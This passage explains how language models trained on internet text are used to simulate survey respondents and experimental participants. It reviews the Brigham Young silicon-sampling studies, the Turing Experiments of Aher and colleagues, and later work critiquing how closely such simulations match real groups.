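# Why language models trained on internet text can approximate the opinions of communities and demographic groups

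## What does it mean for a language model to match a group's opinions?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If the text describes, for example, an elderly Republican from Texas and ends with a survey question for that person, the model often continues with an answer such a person might give. In a method called silicon sampling, researchers repeat this thousands of times, with a different description each time, and compare the answers with those from a real survey. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) reports that social scientists have begun to use such samples as pilots and as substitutes for people who are hard to recruit. Whether the samples are good depends on what counts as a match and on how researchers get answers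 from the model.

### How a prompt changes what a model predicts

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) write this probability as p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) in *Out of One, Many*. In their example, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Because the draw is partly random, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

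The probabilities come from training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term pretraining for the process by which models learn to predict the next word. The model works through a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner the text suggests. Given a question, it may write an answer or add more questions, as in a questionnaire. In post-training, companies usually train the base model further, on examples of good replies and on ratings of its output, until it follows instructions and behaves as a helpful assistant. The models behind ChatGPT and its rivals have all gone through post-training.

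A user can change a model's answers without any further training. The prompt, meaning the text that comes before the answer, shifts the probabilities of everything after it. Researchers call this conditioning. In survey work the conditioning text is often a backstory, a short first-person description of a simulated respondent. One in the style of Argyle and colleagues, who used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, could read:

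> I am 52 years old. I am a woman. I live in Ohio. Politically, I am a strong Democrat. I attend church. In 2016, I voted for

The last sentence breaks off on purpose, so that the next token is the answer.

### From a prompt to a set of answer shares

One way to turn this prompt into numbers is to read the model's probabilities for the next token. Several tokens can refer to the same candidate, so Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and similar tokens, did the same for Clinton, ignored all other tokens and rescaled the two sums to total 1. For example, if the Clinton tokens have a total probability of 0.50 and the Trump tokens 0.30, dividing each by their sum of 0.80 gives 62.5% for Clinton and 37.5% for Trump.

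The alternative to reading a model's probabilities is to let it finish the text many times and count the answers. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, drew 100 free-text answers to each question and used a second language model to sort them into the survey's answer options. They preferred this method because models tend to favour certain positions in a lettered list, whatever the options are. Sorting also introduces errors. The second model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a test set.

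Either procedure gives the shares for one kind of person. A national figure also needs the right mix of people, which internet text does not supply, since the people who write online are not a cross-section of any country. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their backstories from the respondents to real surveys. The population's share for an answer is then a weighted sum:

P(answer) = Σ P(backstory) × P(answer | backstory)

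The survey determines the first factor. The model supplies the second, and if that factor is wrong for a given kind of person, reweighting cannot correct it.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a model matches the topline, the share of a whole population giving each answer. It is harder to match the subgroup distributions, the shares within each demographic group. It is harder still to match the links between a person's answers, such as the tendency of people who support one policy to oppose another. The strongest claim is that a model matches a particular individual's answers.

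A model can match a population's overall level of support for a policy, called the topline, and still be wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy. The topline is 50%. A model that gives 60% and 40% also gets 50%, but it is wrong by 20 points about each group and shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 20. A model that gives 100% and 0% gets the topline right too, but exaggerates the gap. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for the synthetic-respondent company Artificial Societies, suggest that this could happen if a model learns national figures from published polls without learning the figures for each group.

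Averages can also hide a mismatch within a single group. A group split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as one in which everybody is neutral, so a claim that a model matches a subgroup has to cover the share of people choosing each answer. Simulated respondents often vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared them with respondents to the World Values Survey, an academic survey covering many countries, and found that the simulated answers varied less on each of 27 questions.

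A model can also get the shares right on each question but get the links between questions wrong. Suppose half a population supports policy A, the other half supports policy B, and nobody supports both. A model that gets both shares right but treats the two answers as unrelated will produce a sample in which a quarter of the respondents support both policies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared telling a model to answer as a member of a group with training it further on Reddit text by members. Further training brought the answer shares closer to the real ones, while the instruction did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither reproduced those correlations well. The study measured correlations across the average answers of ten groups, so they show how opinions go together between groups more than within one person.

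Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents on their full sets of answers. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the poorly covered respondents, by the same figure among real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second sample of humans would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer independently, using the share of real people who gave it, scored 1.16. The program had access to those shares, which the models lacked, but it is still a weak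 baseline. Some runs with larger models, or with all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, came close to its score or beat it, but none did as well as a statistical model that also copied the correlations between pairs of questions.

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes the best-known study of how well language models match individuals. The study gave a model interview transcripts from 1,000 people, one person at a time. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the resulting agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the agent gets 68% right. A revised abstract of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reports 83% on this measure for agents with interviews and 74% for agents with only demographic facts,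 so most of the score doesn't depend on knowing anything about the person beyond those facts.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it on 164 new outcomes. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the model had only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the model's answers and the real ones. It averaged only about 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. The Stanford team had reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by learning which questions draw high answers from nearly everybody, even if it cannot tell respondents apart. *Out of One, Many* makes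 no claim about individuals; it uses "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in real groups.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of shares

Studies often use two measures to compare a group's real answers with a model's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and modelled shares choosing each answer. It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the answers lie on an ordered scale. To calculate it, researchers add up each set of shares from one end of the scale, then sum the absolute differences between the two running totals at each step.

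| Answer | Real share | Modelled share | Difference | Real running total | Modelled running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 70% | 20 | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Neutral | 30% | 20% | 10 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Disagree | 20% | 10% | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The total variation distance here is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, so one simulated respondent in five would have to switch answers to make the shares match. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, because half of those respondents must move one step, from "agree" to "neutral", and the other half two steps, to "disagree". If the model had given 70%, 30% and 0%, the total variation distance would still be 0.2, but all of those respondents would have to move two steps, and the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.4. The Wasserstein distance makes no sense for a choice between candidates, who have no natural order.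 With unit steps, it can also exceed 1, with a maximum of 3 on a four-option question.

A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, and *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) provides two for its own set of questions. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, produced a total variation distance of 0.363. Drawing 30 answers at random from the group's real shares produced 0.115, so even a perfect simulator would show about that much error with 30 draws.

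### Emulation and estimation

Emulation means having the model answer as individual members of a group and adding up the answers. Estimation means asking the model directly what share of the group would give each answer.

The same model can be good at estimating a group's answers and bad at emulating them. Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4, a post-trained OpenAI model. Its average error was 0.229 when it stated the percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 answers. When the researchers read its next-token probabilities, the error was 0.550, far worse than giving every option an equal share. In a separate trial, they stated a coin's bias in the prompt and asked for a flip, and the next-token probabilities still did not match the stated odds. Repeated calls can also fail to match a known distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They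 Can Describe* (2026) reports that a post-trained model, with known shares as its target, gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. Simulating a hundred respondents this way provides little more information than simulating one. Base models have less of this problem, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found them better at emulation than their post-trained counterparts, which were generally better at estimation.

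Pretraining doesn't explicitly teach a language model which people hold which opinions, but the model could pick this up from its training text in several ways. It may learn from what members of a group write about their own views, recall published polls, repeat what outsiders say about the group, or infer most opinions from a few strong cues such as party. Each explanation implies different successes and failures. A model that recalls polls should do worse on questions that no pollster has published. A model that relies mainly on party should give nearly the same answers for two Democrats of very different age and income. A model that repeats what outsiders say should simulate members who resemble the group's reputation more than they resemble its actual members.

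## What did the Brigham Young and Microsoft experiments find?

Two teams began using GPT-3 as a stand-in for people at about the same time. Political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University gave the model descriptions of real survey respondents and compared its answers with those the respondents had given. The other team, which included a researcher at Microsoft, simulated well-known experiments on human behaviour and varied little about the simulated participants except their names.

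### Algorithmic fidelity and its four criteria

Language models pick up racial, gender and other biases from their training text. Researchers had usually treated bias as a single property of a model, something to measure and reduce. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 has many biases, for and against many groups, and that a suitable backstory in the prompt selects among them. They use the term algorithmic fidelity for how well this works, meaning how closely the model matches real groups in the way ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds go together.

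The concept depends on an assumption about the model's output. If GPT-3 had one general distribution of opinions, a backstory could do little more than nudge it. Argyle and colleagues assume that the output is a mixture of many distributions, and that the right opening text brings out the one that belongs to a particular kind of person. They list four criteria that a model should meet before social scientists rely on it:

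- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** a reader can work out key parts of the backstory from the answer.
- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour in the answers match those in comparable human data.

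Argyle and colleagues set no threshold for meeting any of the criteria. They argue that the right statistic depends on the data, and they ask for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. Readers therefore have to decide how large an error would count as a failure.

### Replacing the model's mix of people with a real one

When GPT-3 is given no backstory, its answers reflect the mix of people in its training text. Silicon sampling keeps P(V | B), the model's estimate of how people with background B vote, but replaces P(B), the model's mix of backgrounds, with the mix in a representative survey. For that survey, Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters.

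Suppose that 30% of young people and 60% of old people support a candidate, and that the model has learned both figures correctly. If young people account for 80% of the model's mix, its overall figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. In a population that is half young and half old, the correct figure is 45%, and weighting the two groups equally is enough to correct the model's figure. The researchers don't have to calculate this, because writing one backstory for each survey respondent gives the simulated sample the survey's mix.

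### Study 1: four words about each party

In a survey called Pigeonholing Partisans, Americans listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Argyle and colleagues wrote a backstory for each of 2,107 respondents, giving the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. They ended each backstory by stating that the person had to write down four words describing a typical supporter of one of the parties, then added "1." so that GPT-3 would continue the list.

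Argyle, Busby and colleagues print several of the results in the paper's appendix, *Supplementary Materials*. For a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3's words for Democrats were "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For an extremely liberal Hispanic man, its words for Republicans were "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". Some lists include traits from the backstory. For an old, poor, liberal woman, GPT-3's words for Democrats were "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor", and all but "Young" also describe her.

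The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, of which 3,592 came from humans and 4,083 from GPT-3. Three people judged each list. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four words give a judge little evidence, so this test is easier for GPT-3 to pass than a conversation would be.

The judges also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. They were right for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Since the backstory stated the party, the result shows that GPT-3 used that label, but not that it could infer a partisan outlook from someone's age or income.

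The human and GPT-3 lists were similar in content, but GPT-3 described partisans somewhat more by the groups they belong to and somewhat less by their character. Judges called 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's extreme. They found personality traits in 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's. According to the appendix, GPT-3's lists mentioned social groups more often, by 7.8 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7.

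### Study 2: votes in three elections

The second study tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the votes that ANES respondents reported for 2012, 2016 and 2020. The backstories gave up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state. Flag feelings and state were missing for 2020. Each backstory ended with "I voted for", and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave the two main candidates. For 2016, GPT-3 gave Trump a 96% probability for a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana who was a strong Republican, and 24% for a 23-year-old white man from Mississippi who leaned Democratic.

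GPT-3's overall Republican vote share was fairly close to the survey's. It was too low in 2012 (39.1% against 40.4% in the survey) and 2016 (43.2% against 47.7%) and too high in 2020 (47.2% against 41.2%), so the errors did not all favour one party.

To compare individual predictions, the researchers counted every probability above 50% as a Republican vote and every one below 50% as a Democratic vote. They then calculated the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes-or-no answer as reflecting a position on a hidden continuous scale and estimates how closely the two scales are correlated. The table shows this correlation for some of the groups, with the percentage of votes that matched in brackets.

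| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.90 (85%) | 0.92 (87%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.90 (85%) | 0.93 (87%) | 0.95 (89%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |
| Black respondents | 0.71 (97%) | 0.87 (96%) | 0.81 (94%) |

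Neither number is easy to interpret on its own. In 2012, GPT-3 predicted 97% of Black respondents' votes correctly, but nearly all of them voted for Obama, so predicting Obama every time would also have scored very well. The appendix reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Kappa was 0.31 for Black respondents in 2012. For the whole sample it was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 in the three elections, which is good but less impressive than correlations above 0.9.

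### What party and ideology contributed

GPT-3 did best on people whose backstory included a strong party loyalty and worst on those whose backstory included "I am an independent". For the pure independents of 2020, its predictions were barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues plausibly explain that such people are hard for anybody to predict because they know and care less about politics and are torn between the parties. A statistical model trained on the same facts would show how predictable these voters are, but the paper compares GPT-3 only with other language models.

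A person's party is a strong predictor of their vote, so a rule that assigns every strong Democrat to the Democrat and every strong Republican to the Republican needs no knowledge of how age, race or religion relate to politics. To find out how much GPT-3 relied on cues like party, Argyle and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the input and measuring how performance changed. For the 2016 election, they tested backstories with one or two facts missing and others with only a single fact.

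Party was the most useful fact. GPT-3 could also predict votes from ideology, though less well. No single fact accounted for all of the full backstory's accuracy, and a few, such as state and political interest, made predictions slightly worse. Without party and ideology, the other eight facts together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone, so GPT-3 was combining demographic and other cues rather than only matching party names. The high correlations in the table come from backstories that included party and ideology, so they do not measure how well the model predicts votes from demographics alone.

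GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so its match with the 2020 votes cannot come from recalling the election result or polls from that year, although the text could contain polls from the early campaign. Argyle and colleagues take the match as a sign that the method can work beyond the training period. But the 2020 prompt, unlike the earlier ones, stated that Donald Trump was the Republican candidate and Joe Biden the Democratic one. A reader who knew nothing about either man could therefore have predicted that a strong Democrat would vote for Biden, and party loyalty is enough to explain most of the votes.

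The appendix reports that a much smaller model, from the GPT-Neo family, predicted these votes nearly as well as GPT-3. It has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Party also matters most for predicting votes in later simulations. *ElectionSim* (2024) describes a similar ablation with a wider set of questions. Removing party hurt vote predictions more than removing ideology did, but removing ideology hurt the answers more overall. That fits the idea that party is a direct cue to how someone votes, while ideology is a broader guide to their opinions.

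Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, simulated the same three elections with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent Anthropic model, and a small model from Meta's Llama family. Their profiles included ideology but not party, and the models still predicted individual votes with about 85% accuracy. However, the simulated vote share of some demographic groups was off by 10 points or more. This can happen because opposite errors cancel out across the population, while errors within one group may all be in the same direction. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, without lowering accuracy, apparently because the models had given gender too much weight. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%.

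This is a reason to be cautious about the original table. Argyle and colleagues report correlations and agreement for each group, and both can be high even when the model's estimate of the group's vote share is wrong.

### Study 3: predicting a twelfth answer from eleven

The third study had GPT-3 predict more than votes. The researchers took twelve items from the 2016 ANES: gender, race, age, education, church attendance, feelings about the flag, discussing politics, interest in politics, turnout, vote, ideology and party. For each respondent, they wrote a mock interview with the person's real answers to eleven items and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth. They repeated this for each item, which took more than 50,000 prompts for 4,270 people. For the analysis, they merged turnout and vote into one item and kept the roughly 1,780 people with no missing answers.

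Argyle and colleagues did not ask whether GPT-3 gave each person's actual answer. They asked whether the links between items were as strong in GPT-3's answers as in the human ones, and measured the links with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of categories in whichever item has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts in a cross-table differ from those expected if the answers were unrelated. A V of 0 means one answer gives no information about the other, and higher values mean a closer link. Among the human respondents, V was 0.47 for party and vote and 0.04 for gender and education.

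The average difference between the human values and GPT-3's was 0.026, and Argyle and colleagues call the correspondence "stunning". But this figure averages positive and negative differences, which partly cancel out (the 2022 preprint gives it as −0.026). The 110 differences listed in the appendix range from −0.17 to 0.24, and their average is about 0.054 if the signs are ignored. That is about a third of the average link among the human respondents, which is only about 0.16.

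Including age makes the match between GPT-3 and the human data look better than it is. Each year of age seems to be a separate category in the appendix. With about 70 categories and 1,781 people, age would have a Cramér's V of about 0.2 even with an unrelated item. Nearly all the values that involve age are close to 0.2 in both the human and GPT-3 data, so those pairs would match no matter what GPT-3 answered. Without them, the average difference between the human and GPT-3 values rises to about 0.063, and the average human value falls to about 0.15.

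The strongest political links remained in GPT-3's answers. The V between party and vote was 0.37 for GPT-3 and 0.47 for humans, and the V between party and ideology was 0.32 for GPT-3 and 0.37 for humans. Other links nearly disappeared. The V between ideology and church attendance was 0.28 for humans but 0.07 when GPT-3 had to predict church attendance. On average, GPT-3's links were a little weaker than the real ones.

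GPT-3 could also get the relationships between characteristics roughly right but the totals wrong. About half of the human respondents were men, while GPT-3 answered "male" for about 80% of all respondents. Their average age was 50, but GPT-3's predictions averaged 35. It predicted that almost everyone was white and that 2% were Black, compared with about 10% in the survey. When the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to almost zero, GPT-3 answered "white" for everybody. It made these errors even though each prompt contained eleven true facts about the person. Silicon sampling is meant to avoid this kind of skew by taking people's backgrounds from a survey.

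How closely GPT-3's votes match the survey depends heavily on how researchers read its answers. In Study 2, GPT-3's 2016 vote share for Trump was within five points of the survey's. Study 3 listed "someone else" as an option, and GPT-3 chose it for about half of the voters, compared with a tenth in the survey. Study 2 could not have revealed this because it counted only tokens for the two main candidates and parties.

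Study 3 also gave GPT-3 far more than demographics. When the model predicted someone's vote, the interview already contained the person's party and ideology, and when it predicted party, the interview contained the vote. The study measures how well GPT-3 predicts one of a person's answers when it has most of the others, which is a different task from inferring a group's opinions from its age, race and education. To use the method on a new population, a researcher would first have to survey that population on most of the same questions.

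Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated Study 3 in 66 alternative set-ups. Researchers running such studies must choose the model, the sampling settings, the prompt format and how much information to include about each person, among other things. The correlation between the human links and the simulated ones ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the set-ups. In a separate test with 252 set-ups and two psychological scales, set-ups that did well on one measure of fidelity often did badly on another. A good result from one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a differently designed simulation will work.

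### The Turing Experiment

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a machine can pass for a single human. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed a Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants. A program writes a text that describes a participant and an experimental situation, and the language model fills in what the participant does. The finished text records one simulated run, and repeating this for many participants gives a dataset that researchers can compare with the human results.

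Aher and colleagues described their participants by little more than name. They used American census data to choose 100 surnames for each of five racial groups. At least 90% of the people with each surname had reported belonging to that group. Combining the 500 surnames with "Mr." and "Ms." gave 1,000 participants, such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner. The prompts did not mention age, income, party or ideology. A name provides much less information than a backstory, but it cannot reveal the answer as a party label can.

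When the participant had a choice between fixed options, Aher and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the options and rescaled them to total 1, much as Argyle and colleagues did with candidates. They used the term "validity rate" for the total before rescaling. If it is low, the model is likely to write something other than one of the options. They revised their prompts until the validity rate was high, and only then looked at the results, to avoid choosing, perhaps unintentionally, the wording that gave the most human-looking outcome.

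The researchers compared several OpenAI models, from small, cheap ones to text-davinci-002, a large version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. In the last experiment, they added newer models, including GPT-4.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real people often reject offers they find unfair.

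Aher and colleagues simulated the second player's decision for 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. With text-davinci-002, the simulated players followed the human pattern, rarely accepting $0 or $1 and almost always accepting $5 or more. The smaller models' decisions did not depend on the size of the offer. Two accepted nearly every offer, and another rejected nearly all of them.

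Names consistently affected whether offers were accepted. Pairs of names with higher than average acceptance rates at $1 also tended to have higher rates at $2, $3 and $4, with correlations above 0.9. Much of this effect came from gender. On average, men accepted $2 offers from women 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 offers from men 20% of the time. Pairs of men and pairs of women had similar acceptance rates.

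Aher and colleagues link this to the "chivalry hypothesis", according to which men are more willing to accept a poor offer from a woman. Human studies have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but not always in the same direction. The match with the human curve is therefore evidence about people in general, but there is no comparable human figure to confirm the 40-point gap between the groups. That gap could be large and stable and still be wrong. This was also the only one of the four experiments in which the researchers compared groups. The racially varied surnames made the sample more diverse, but the researchers did not test whether each racial group behaved like its real counterpart.

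### Misleading sentences and electric shocks

A garden-path sentence is grammatical but misleads readers at first, as in "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". Readers first assume Anna is dressing the baby, and have to start again when they reach "spit up". A comma after "dressed" removes the problem. Aher and colleagues took 24 such sentences and their versions with the comma from earlier research, and asked simulated participants whether each was grammatical. With text-davinci-002, the simulated participants judged every garden-path sentence ungrammatical more often than its version with the comma. The comparison with humans is indirect, because the original human study measured how often people went on misunderstanding the sentences.

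The third experiment simulated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The supposed victim, an actor, pounded on the wall and stopped answering after the 20th shock, at 300 volts, but the experimenter told the participant to continue. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the final shock, at 450 volts.

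For this simulation, the researchers let text-davinci-002 write freely. At each of the 30 shock levels, the program described the situation and the model wrote what the participant did next. The program then called the model again to classify the action as giving the shock or refusing. After a refusal, the program added one of Milgram's instructions to continue and tried again, up to four times. In one run, the model wrote that Mr. Lopez kept giving shocks while sweating and shaking, and later ran out of the room.

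Of the 100 simulated participants, 75% obeyed to the end, compared with 65% in Milgram's study. Milgram's study had only 40 participants, so the difference could easily be chance. The timing was similar too. Of the 25 runs that stopped early, 23 did so after the 20th shock, when the victim began to protest.

### The hyper-accuracy distortion

The fourth experiment was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle of many people's guesses is often close to the truth although most individual guesses are not. The simulated participants answered ten general-knowledge questions and were told to make their best guess if unsure. For five of the questions, the researchers had answers from a human study. The table shows the median answer, with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, in brackets. A range of 0 means at least half of the participants gave the same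 answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Humans | GPT-3 base model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
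| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

Most of the participants simulated with text-davinci-003 answered all ten questions exactly right, which Aher and colleagues call the hyper-accuracy distortion. Few real people know the melting point of aluminium, and human errors on such questions follow a pattern. The median human guess for the length of a Martian year, for example, was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth. The newer models reproduced neither the spread of human answers nor this shared mistake.

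The base model did not have this problem, but it did not simulate people accurately either. Its answers were more spread out than people's on three of the five questions. The largest model had been the most realistic in the other three experiments, so it was surprising that the newer models did worse here. Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training OpenAI uses to make its models more truthful and helpful. The distortion grew from one version of GPT-3 to the next, as this explanation predicts, but OpenAI had not published enough about the versions to show whether it was correct.

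Simulated answers can also vary too little on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to converge on. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour (2026)* reports a similar problem in simulations of 15 social science studies. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the spread of the answers. The average error in d was 0.798 for a Qwen model without special training, and between 1.254 and 3.895 for three more capable models. In one of the studies, the three stronger models' answers did not vary at all within a condition. When the spread is too small, even a modest difference between conditions produces an enormous d, which exaggerates the effect.

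### Had the models already read about these experiments?

Many textbooks and websites describe Milgram's study, and Aher and colleagues thought the training text almost certainly described all four experiments, so a model might reproduce the published results without simulating anyone. To check for this, they wrote new versions of three of the experiments.

For the garden-path test, the researchers wrote 24 new sentences, and text-davinci-002 again treated them as less grammatical than the versions with commas. For the wisdom-of-crowds test, they wrote five more questions, such as the number of keys on a piano, and the hyper-accuracy appeared there too.

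In the replacement for Milgram's study, participants believed they were reading to a sleepy driver to keep her awake, and had to press a button that briefly submerged her in water whenever she drove dangerously. After 20 submersions she pulled over and started honking her horn, and after two more she fell silent. Once again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, and the refusals clustered around the point where the driver stopped cooperating.

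This makes it unlikely that the model was copying a passage about electric shocks. It is weaker evidence against a looser kind of recall, because the new scenario had the same structure, the same number of steps before the victim's protest and nearly the same instructions to continue. Aher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. There are also no human results for the new scenario to compare with the model's. There was no new version of the Ultimatum Game, where the model's results matched human data most closely.

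*Bias Cascade* (2026) suggests that knowing about an experiment is not enough for a model to reproduce it reliably, though prior exposure could still explain a successful replication. It describes tests of whether models that know a classic effect also show it in a simulation. Adding historical material about the classic studies to the prompt did not improve the results. Giving a model its own statement of what should happen raised one score only from 0.453 to 0.520. Small changes in the wording of the role instructions had a large effect.

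### Opinions may be easier to simulate than behaviour

Aher and colleagues compared their work with the Brigham Young study and suggested that surveys may be the easier task, because correlations between political opinions and demographic attributes are "strongly present in the Internet training data". People often write about how Democrats, Texans or churchgoers vote, and they mention their own politics alongside other facts about themselves. They write less often about what someone would do in a laboratory, and people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions.

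The suggestion fits the results of both papers. GPT-3 came closest to the survey data where the link was strong and widely discussed, such as the one between party and vote. It did badly on links that people write about less, such as the one between political interest and discussing politics. That link had a V of 0.40 among the human respondents and 0.16 in GPT-3's predictions of who discusses politics. But neither team counted how often these links occur in the training text, so the suggested cause remains a guess.

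The two papers showed that a short description can shift a language model's answers in the same direction as real differences between people, without additional training. They also showed that how closely the answers match depends heavily on the model, the question and the facts in the prompt. They did not establish how the model acquired this ability. Both teams used OpenAI's paid interface, which let them send prompts and read the output. Argyle and colleagues assumed that the model contains a mixture of many distributions and that a backstory selects one of them, but their results would look much the same if the model were responding mostly to party labels.

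Aher and colleagues described, but did not run, an experiment that could separate two of the possible explanations. It would use a task at which a majority and a minority group perform equally well, but at which the minority is widely stereotyped as worse. If a model simulates equal performance, it has learned something about how members of the minority behave, whereas if it simulates a gap, it has learned what other people say about them.

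## How closely do recent models match real groups?

Researchers have since run similar tests on models much stronger than GPT-3 and reached conflicting conclusions. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached a positive conclusion. The conclusions conflict partly because the papers define a match differently.

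### An early challenge, from 2023

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained OpenAI model that is long out of date. For each of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES, they gave the model the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. Answering as that person, the model rated 16 groups, including the two parties, Muslims, Christians and immigrants, on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). About 30 simulated versions of each respondent produced 3.6 million ratings in total.

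The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less. Bisbee and colleagues found a larger problem when they ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as education, when the others stay the same. Political scientists often use surveys to make such estimates. Of the estimates from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed from those from the real survey by more than chance would explain, and 32% of those, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign. A researcher relying on them would have reported, for example, that a group feels warmer towards immigrants than others do when its real members feel cooler.

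The results were also unstable. The same prompt gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April because OpenAI had changed the model. The earlier version became unavailable after September. Small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed the results. Most of the model's accuracy depended on the political facts in the description. When Bisbee and colleagues asked it to answer as an "average" citizen, its answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

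The ANES could itself be wrong about American opinion, as Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge, and there is no census of opinions to check it against. But an error in the survey would not explain why the same prompt produced different answers three months apart.

### Pew's test of digital twins

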